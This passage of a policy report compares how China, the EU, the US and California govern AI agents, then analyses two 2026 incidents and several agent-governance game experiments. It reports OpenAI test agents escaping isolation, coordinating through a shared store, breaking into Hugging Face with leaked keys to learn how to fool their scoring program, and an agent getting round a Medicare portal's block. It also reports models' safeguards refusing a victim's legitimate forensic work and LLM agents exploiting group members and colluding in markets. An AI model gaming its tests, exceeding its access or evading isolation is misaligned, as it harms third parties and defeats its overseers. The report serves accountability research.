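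China has nevertheless planned for the whole ecosystem more directly than the other three governments. In May, three authorities led by the Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines cover registration platforms, digital identities and shared protocols. The newsletter Geopolitechs interprets them as a plan for an internet where AI systems deal directly with one another.

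The seven parts would not by themselves have prevented the glove order. Both agents would have had valid codes and passed each other's checks, and a general standard for all industries is unlikely to settle what "authorised" means to a medical distributor. However, the architecture includes shared services that route messages between agents, and the operator of such a service could in principle notice that one request had produced five orders. The ministry describes routing as a way to connect agents, not to monitor them. An operator that did monitor them could also see a great deal of private business.

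### The European Union: powers over the model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents, and for the systems that companies build with them. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information from the company that provides a model;
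- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers reach any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Thousands of owners may run agents on the same model, so the Commission could change how all of those agents behave with a single order to the provider, without having to find the owners. Such orders work less well for models that people can download. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall a model once copies have left its provider's control, and that a self-hosted agent may run on such a copy.

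The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of a powerful model and the scale of the harm they could cause, so a single model can pose a systemic risk without interacting with any other. This differs from a system-level hazard like the one in the glove order, which the three programs could have caused with models of any size.

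The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules goes further, listing collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that a provider should consider. This should lead signatories to ask how their models treat other companies' agents. But each provider is responsible for its own model, and none has to test several models in combination.

The EU AI Act's rules on AI systems do not mention agents by name. If one company makes both a model and an agent that runs on it, the AI Office can supervise both. Otherwise, national authorities are mainly responsible for supervision. When agents from three providers cause harm together, the Act gives no body the specific task of examining all three at once.

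It comes closest in its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. Once these rules apply, the maker of a high-risk system will have to plan for misuse that could foreseeably result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", and make the system resilient to errors caused by such interaction. An agent that buys gloves would probably not count as high-risk, and makers of systems that do count can plan only for the interactions they foresee.

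### The United States: voluntary standards and a voluntary accord

NIST, a federal agency that develops technical standards, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

The initiative's first publications were requests for comment and contained no rules. NIST invited comments on threats to agents until 9 March and on a paper about applying existing login standards to agents until 2 April. The open questions included how to limit an agent's permissions and how to withdraw its access mid-task. Both problems also arise when agents hire other agents.

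NIST cannot require anyone to use its standards, but the law firm expects them to become "effectively mandatory". It predicts that large customers will write the standards into contracts, regulators will borrow them, and people who sue over an agent's conduct will cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Law firms benefit when clients believe such predictions, but this one is plausible for businesses that sign contracts and are easy to sue.

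It is less plausible for self-hosted agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent had not properly identified itself on Amazon's systems. Amazon could sue because it knew which company was responsible for the agent. An online shop that lost money to an anonymous agent would not know whom to sue.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to strengthen their internal controls and accept outside auditors, but no law enforces their promises. Mondaq's review of the month's legislation, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, contrasts this federal preference for industry self-regulation with California's new laws. The accord applies to companies that develop models, so it does not cover the owners of agents.

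The federal government can still act abruptly, as it did in June 2026 when it directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models after somebody reported a way around their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Owners anywhere whose agents relied on those models presumably lost access too. Ordering a developer to restrict its models can therefore stop many owners' agents quickly, but if the developer can't identify users, it also stops agents the order wasn't meant to cover.

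### California: a register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate the people who check AI systems but do not require anyone to have a system checked.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls that an AI product needs to comply with state law. According to the text of the act in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for the matter being audited. They must also tell the client which relevant evidence they could not obtain.

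The agency can remove an auditor who breaks these rules, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them, so even this small arrangement has two centres of authority.

To register, an auditor mainly has to submit information about its business and methods. SB 813 adds an optional, more demanding status called "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for awarding this status and procedures for withdrawing it. It must consider an applicant's technical expertise, risk assessment methods and independence. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets verifiers accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess if the fee does not depend on the result.

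Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside leading AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Neither act contains these plans for further action.

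California's audits, like the safety checks in the glove order, each cover a single company. If the clinics had hired a registered auditor, the auditor would have confirmed that the purchasing agent never approved an order without a manager. The auditor might also have recorded that it could not see the distributor's logs, which would at least have shown the clinics where their evidence ended. But the approval step was the clinics' own policy and probably had nothing to do with state law, in which case the audit would not have been a covered audit.

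### What happened to the legal benefit

SB 813 changed so much during its passage that some descriptions of it are wrong. It began as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep records. Senator Jerry McNerney then turned it into a plan for private regulators whose approval would protect AI developers from lawsuits. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how that protection was removed.

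| Version | Who approves the private verifiers | Legal benefit for the company that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new expert commission | None |
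| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | A court may treat the audit as evidence |

The first version could have blocked a claim by someone injured by a certified product, even if the developer had been careless. The second version, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes, shifted the burden of proof but still applied to harm from any model or application that a private regulator had certified.

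Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can cite the audit as evidence that it took care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was too narrow. The audit could also help the injured person, because a covered audit must describe deficiencies, and a developer that ignored them would look careless.

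The benefit for developers is now modest, so they have less reason to volunteer for an audit. They also have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a favourable report no longer protects them from a claim. Other laws will create some demand for audits. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits.

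### Regulatory markets

California's verifiers resemble an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call "regulatory markets". Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their proposal divides the work differently:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
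2. Private regulators develop methods for achieving those outcomes and apply to the government for a licence.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcomes, and withdraws the licences of those that do not.

Competition should reward regulators for cheaper and better methods, but it could also reward them for leniency. If one regulator has a 30% chance of rejecting a product and another has a 5% chance, a developer that cares only about approval will choose the second. The scheme therefore depends on the fourth step. The government must be able to tell that the second regulator approves dangerous products, preferably before they hurt anyone, and must be willing to shut it down.

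California adopted part of this design. It will approve private verifiers and can withdraw approval, but developers do not have to hire one, and the state has not set an outcome for verifiers to achieve. An agency that checks verifiers' expertise and paperwork may not notice that their clients' products are causing harm.

A draft federal bill is closer to the original idea. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released for discussion in June 2026. The act would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal centre would license the verifiers, discipline them and refer problems to the Attorney General. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that requires annual audits but does not create a licensing system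 for auditors.

Licensed verifiers would still have trouble with open agent ecosystems. If the three companies in the glove order had each hired a different verifier, each verifier would have approved one company's controls, and none would have examined how the three sets of controls worked together. The government could require verifiers, as a condition of their licence, to share records or jointly test products that often interact. Neither California's law nor the committee's summary of the federal draft includes such a condition.

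A verifier also finds it hard to be independent when the developer controls the materials it needs. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on McNerney's website, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did much of the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

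An investigator that needs such a large gift depends on the giver's goodwill for its next inquiry, though the gift doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. Models from the same company also tend to make the same mistakes. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent either problem. The agency could address both in its criteria, which must cover conflicts of interest and may also cover methods.

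### Support from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed the two California bills in August 2026, and OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treats this as a reason for suspicion, as its title makes plain. (The article also describes the expert commission as part of SB 813, although legislators had removed it.)

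Supporters see the laws as a limit on the industry. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state cannot expect AI companies to "simply grade" their own homework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a company can still assess itself unless another law requires an audit.

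OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have backed the California laws only because those laws require nothing of them. The committee's analysis records that both companies also supported the Illinois bill, which would make them pay for an audit every year. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement on the California bills also called for mandatory national requirements.

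George Stigler would have looked at whether mandatory audits affect competitors. They could protect the leading companies, because an audit costs a large developer a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one. The Illinois bill limits this effect, since it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A single national rule would also spare the leading companies from complying with many different state laws.

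Other parts of the industry opposed the bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that California could add to fragmentation by creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission in the June version, arguing that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every use of AI, from health care to transport. Its argument resembles the polycentric claim that knowledge is local, although the chamber also represents companies that would rather avoid new rules.

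Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, worried about political control instead. The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members, and Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of them. McNerney agreed to add appointments by both houses, but the enacted law has no commission and gives the work to an agency under the governor.

Companies may have the most influence after the law is enacted, when the agency writes its criteria. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their technical knowledge, just as federal regulators need the knowledge of the power companies that draft grid standards. The law lists consumer, labour and civil society groups among the parties the agency should consult "as appropriate", but does not guarantee them a place in the working groups. It also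 does not mention people who deal with other owners' agents but have none of their own.

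## Two incidents of 2026 that crossed company boundaries

When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim can see the damage and the owner can switch the agent off, but neither may know who the other is. OpenAI's agents caused two such incidents in mid-2026, one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other at a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, but the Australian government did not know about the other one until OpenAI told it.

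### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But the agents all installed software from one internal store, and some found they could leave messages for each other there. On 8 July agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

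Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack that followed. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They searched for clues in test records on Hugging Face, which they entered with access keys that its users had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

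| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm detects scanning of OpenAI's internal network | Test agents were exchanging messages through the store | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds signs of a takeover of the store, rebuilds it and resumes testing | The store had been insecure, but the leaders of its response did not know about the messages | Nothing |
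| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in | Somebody was attacking it, by about 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | It learns of the attack by the next day | AI agents had attacked it, but not whose |
| 19 July | Agents take over more of OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm | Its agents were misbehaving, but not that they had attacked Hugging Face | No change |
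| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files | Its agents had probably carried out the attack | The same |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published theirs the same day.

### Who could stop the agents

Only OpenAI could stop the agents at the source, and it missed two chances to do so before the attack. On 27 June the staff on duty traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline, but two days later it restarted the tests on a rebuilt version, in which agents soon found another flaw. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

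Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security software flagged the intrusion and its staff closed the hole and replaced the affected keys. The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. The attack may already have been fading by the time the company responded. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs.

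None of this stopped OpenAI's other agents. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating the alarm of 19 July, it found Hugging Face access keys in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

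During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. If it had the server name by 16 July, it already had a clue to the source but did not recognise it. Its login records would have been little help because the agents had used other people's keys.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. The alarm of 19 July came from agents in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without that alarm, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the connection.

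### What the outside investigators could examine

Several organisations then reconstructed the attack from different records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It had first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack and blocked the requests. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. If every capable model had had the same restrictions, Hugging Face would not have saved that time.

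Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI's first public statement (2026) had said they were after solutions to the test. The agents could already produce the required answers by a shortcut, but expected the program to detect it and fail them.

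However, the investigators worked on OpenAI's terms. They spent six days at its offices without payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded its safeguards and its own investigation. That period left out the week in which the two companies discovered each other, so the public account of detection and notification comes from the companies themselves.

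A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested a law for sufficiently serious incidents. It would require AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour back to a model's training, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

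### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. When Medicare's statistics portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

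OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour because of the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the government on 10 September, at a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the access. The government may have been slow too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

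Albanese said the government believed "at this stage" that the agent had probably not reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and a forensic investigation with the country's signals intelligence agency was only beginning. OpenAI's own review also found no evidence of access to patient records.

The number of affected websites was less certain. In September the deputy prime minister described the agent's visits to three other official sites as entirely normal. By the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

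At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Staff had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers. Kwon replied that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, and agreed this was a mistake. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's email.

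The government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome it. He said the company now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and monitors models in real time during tests. These practices had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

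Finding older incidents is much harder. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. The committee could do little to check this because Anthropic holds the transcripts.

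### What a duty to report would have changed

The strongest support the two incidents give for a central integrator is that no public body had a duty to connect the victim of an agent's attack with the agent's owner. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but the two companies made the connection themselves.

If both OpenAI and Hugging Face had reported to a central body, it would have known by 16 July that agents at OpenAI had been attacking the company's software store and that unidentified agents had broken into Hugging Face. It could have asked OpenAI to check its logs at once, which might have identified the source of the break-in up to four days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before 19 July. To prevent the break-in, the body would have had to act on the first report alone and keep the tests closed.

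In the Australian incident, 84 days passed between the agent's access and OpenAI's email. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first 44 days, so a duty to report immediately could have shortened the delay by at most 40 days. Shortening it further would have required either OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked or the portal's operator to notice the intrusion.

A reporting duty that applied only to victims would have achieved nothing in the Medicare case, because the victim had noticed nothing to report. Developers would have to report too, as the EU's AI Act already requires for serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

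The Hugging Face case gives more support to polycentric governance. The victim contained the attack without waiting for an authority, and the victim, the developer and outside evaluators reconstructed it together. But Hugging Face had skilled security staff, published what it knew within days, and already had OpenAI as a customer. The Medicare portal was an outdated system whose operator did not know anything had happened.

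Notification can work without a central body when people already have a custom to follow. Security researchers have long reported flaws to software makers. OpenAI did the same on 6 July, a day after it discovered the takeover of its software store, when it reported the flaw that had allowed the takeover to JFrog, which makes the store's software. No similar custom existed for telling an organisation that an agent had entered its systems, and Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. A public body could help by keeping a list of whom to contact at each organisation, which would require no power over the developers.

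### One owner, many agents

Every agent known to have taken part in these incidents belonged to OpenAI. The incidents show gaps between a developer and the organisations its agents reached, but they don't show agents with different owners failing together.

The Hugging Face attack resembled a system-level hazard in one respect. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But a single owner, OpenAI, had the authority to inspect the agents' logs and stop their runs. It was in effect their central integrator, with more control than any regulator is likely to have over an open ecosystem. It still failed to stop them in time, because the staff who saw the message board in June let the test continue, and the leaders of the July response did not know the board existed. A central integrator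 for many owners could fail in the same way if its staff did not recognise a warning or pass it on.

Agents would also be harder to halt in an ecosystem with many owners. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym throughout the company on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down every use of the main model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. If the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 700 different owners, someone would have had to find each owner before the agents could be stopped.

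## Experiments in which AI agents form or receive authorities

Researchers have begun to use games to test how AI agents choose an authority and respond to one, which the incidents at OpenAI did not show. In some games, agents form groups and pick leaders, and in others the experimenters set rules and penalties. Only points are at stake, but unlike with a stock market, researchers can run a game dozens of times and change one rule at a time.

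### How large can an accountable group be?

A monitoring service for agents costs each owner less when more owners share it, but the operator of a large service may not care much about losing one customer. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this conflict. Agents can stay on their own or join a group under a leader, called a centre. A centre can exploit its members, and they can respond only by leaving.

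The model uses six quantities:

- κ is the fixed cost of running a group for one round. The *m* agents in a group, including the centre, split it equally. An agent on its own pays all of it.
- ℓ is what each member loses per round by giving up control. The centre keeps control, so it loses nothing.
- *d* is what the centre takes per round from each member it exploits.
- *L* is the number of rounds in a period. Nobody can leave until the period ends.
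- α is the chance that a member notices the exploitation and leaves at the end of the period.
- δ is the chance, after each round, that the game continues.

An agent on its own pays κ a round, while a member of a group pays κ/*m* plus ℓ. If the centre behaves, joining is therefore worthwhile when κ/*m* + ℓ ≤ κ, which gives a minimum size:

*m* ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

The maximum size depends on how much the centre could gain by exploiting members. Exploiting one member yields *d* in the first round and, in each later round, an expected gain of *d* times the probability that the game has lasted that long. The expected total over a whole period is *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ).

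If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), a difference of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). The centre pays this difference in every later round, so its expected loss is α × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × δᴸ/(1 − δ). The threat of exit deters exploitation if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (*d*(1 − δᴸ))

In a large group, one departure barely affects the centre. If κ is 1, losing a member raises the centre's share from 0.33 to 0.50 in a group of three, but only from 0.033 to 0.034 in a group of 30.

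Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1. The minimum size is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three agents. The right-hand side of the second condition is about 48.5, so a group of seven meets it (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight does not (8 × 7 = 56).

Accountable groups therefore have three to seven agents. Dividing 30 agents into such groups takes 5 to 10 centres, since four groups of seven hold only 28 agents and eleven groups of three would need 33. Under these assumptions, accountable governance has to be polycentric. The model's centres share no rules and have no forum for settling disputes, so they are polycentric in a weaker sense than in Vincent Ostrom's work.

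The result depends heavily on α. The table applies the same formulas to a case where an exploited member has only a 10% chance of noticing and leaving.

| Group size | Centre's gain from exploiting one member for a period | Expected loss if exit is certain | Expected loss if exit has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 15.8 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.70 | 0.17 |

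When the chance is 10%, exit deters exploitation only in groups of two, which are too small to be worth joining, so no accountable group exists, whether there is one centre or ten. The chance has to reach about 12% before even groups of three become accountable.

Low values of α are plausible for agents, because a member cannot leave over something it has not noticed. In the glove order, for example, the clinics' log showed nothing wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap but split into many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. That fits the model's prediction that better detection makes larger groups accountable.

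Easier exit has a similar effect. The maximum size would rise from 7 to 16 if members could leave after every round, and fall to 3 if they had to wait 20 rounds. A rule that let owners move their agents and records quickly between platforms could therefore make larger platforms accountable.

### Thirty agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran this game with GPT-6 Luna, a small model from OpenAI. Each run had 30 agents and 20 periods of five rounds. In five runs, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group containing everyone. In the other five, all agents began on their own and could volunteer to lead.

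At the end of each period, exploited members had to leave their centre. Centres then decided whether to continue, and the remaining members decided whether to stay. Agents without a group could volunteer as a new centre, join an existing one or remain alone. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment".

| | Started with one centre | Started with none |
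|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' time spent under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

All ten runs became polycentric at some point, and 117 of the 200 periods met the definition in the table's first row. But the groups did not last. Some grew to 14 agents before their centres exploited members. The members then left, and new groups formed. The longest unbroken polycentric stretch lasted ten periods.

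The definition also depends only on size, so a period could count as polycentric even if it was full of exploitation. Agents spent most of their time outside the range in which the model predicts that centres will behave well.

The centres' share can exceed 100% because members can end up worse off than they would have been alone. Members were worse off overall in the runs that started with one centre. But some of the centres' advantage does not involve exploitation, because a centre splits the fixed cost without giving up control. An honest centre would receive 83% of the gains in a group of three and 36% in a group of seven. The time members spent under exploitation is therefore better evidence of abuse than the centres' share.

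### Why certain exit did not deter exploitation

Centres kept exploiting members even though every exploited member had to leave. In the model, nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations somebody often did. New members could join, and before each later decision about which group to join, a former member had a 50% chance of regaining the option to return. Some centres cited these replacements in their written explanations as a reason to exploit.

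According to the formulas, if an agent leaves a centre's group of seven and is replaced one period later, the centre loses about 0.11, compared with the 1.96 it gained from exploitation. Even in a group of three, it loses only 0.78.

Newcomers also could not learn how a centre had treated others, because agents could see the size of every group but not who had exploited whom. The groundwater pumpers in California, by contrast, received a yearly list of what everyone had taken. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues name reputation, audits, collective exit and legal penalties as possible ways to keep larger groups accountable, but did not test them.

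The simulations therefore show what happens when members are easy to replace, but do not test the upper limit of seven under the model's own assumptions. They used only five random seeds, all with one model, and the decisions within each run influenced one another, so the gap between 52.9% and 42.2% could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat. The payoffs are also stylised, in that exploitation transfers a fixed amount and every victim notices it, which makes leaving more reliable than it would be among real owners.

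### Many centres that behave alike

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish "structural polycentricity", or how many centres hold authority, from "behavioural diversity", or whether those centres act differently. A system may have ten centres that all exploit their members in the same circumstances. An ecosystem with many centres could have little behavioural diversity if most of them ran on the same model, or on models that tend to make the same errors.

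To test whether the choice of model matters, GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, was shown the situations Luna had faced, without Luna's answers. The two models were almost equally willing to lead. Luna volunteered in 96.5% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2%.

Sol and Luna differed more once they had power. In 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol began exploiting at least one more member 41.8% of the time, and Luna 31.8%. In groups of three to seven agents, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna. In larger groups, they were 44% and 28%. When Luna did exploit, it chose a larger share of the available members than Sol did, but Sol selected more new victims per decision on average.

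The models agreed on whether to exploit in 66% of cases, compared with about 53% if their decisions had been unrelated. Some of the extra agreement may come from situations in which any centre would be inclined to exploit.

The written explanations suggest a possible reason for the difference. In the 440 cases in which only Sol exploited, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's mostly concerned the members who would replace them. Models' explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, but Sol's reasoning was closer to what happened in the runs.

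This comparison involves only two models from one family, so it does not show that larger models make worse leaders. It also did not test whether two centres running on the same model make the same decisions at the same time. Sol never played a whole game, so nobody knows what groups of Sol agents would form.

Diversity among centres would help members only if they could tell the centres apart. A clinic whose agent could choose between a Luna centre and a Sol centre would do better to join the Luna centre, but in this game it could learn that only by joining one.

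### Fines for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a ready-made authority. Their experiment repeats a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which two language models ran competing firms. In this setup, called a Cournot market, each firm decides how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises.

The firms can collude without communicating if each makes only one product. In the 2024 study, a product's price was 100 minus half of the firms' combined output of it. Suppose the first firm makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the second firm's costs are reversed. If they compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 a round and buyers pay about 63 per unit. If each makes only the product it can make at lower cost, each can earn 1,800 by charging 70.

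Each firm therefore gains 356 a round by dividing the market. A penalty deters this if its probability times its size is at least that gain. At a 50% probability, for example, the penalty must be at least 711.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first there were no rules. In the second, each firm's instructions included a written ban on collusion. The third used a "governance graph", a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and what moves it from one to another:

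1. A program checks output and market shares for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. A firm under suspicion first gets a warning.
3. If the signs continue, it pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
4. As a last resort, the firm has to stop production for several rounds.
5. A firm that competes again can recover its good standing.

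The rules use a format that Elinor Ostrom helped develop, and the penalties rise with repeated offences, as her design principles recommend.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

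The written ban made little difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, through actual penalties as well as the threat of them. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm faced some penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

Firms run by models from two suppliers colluded about as much as firms run by the same model, so models from different suppliers do not necessarily behave differently.

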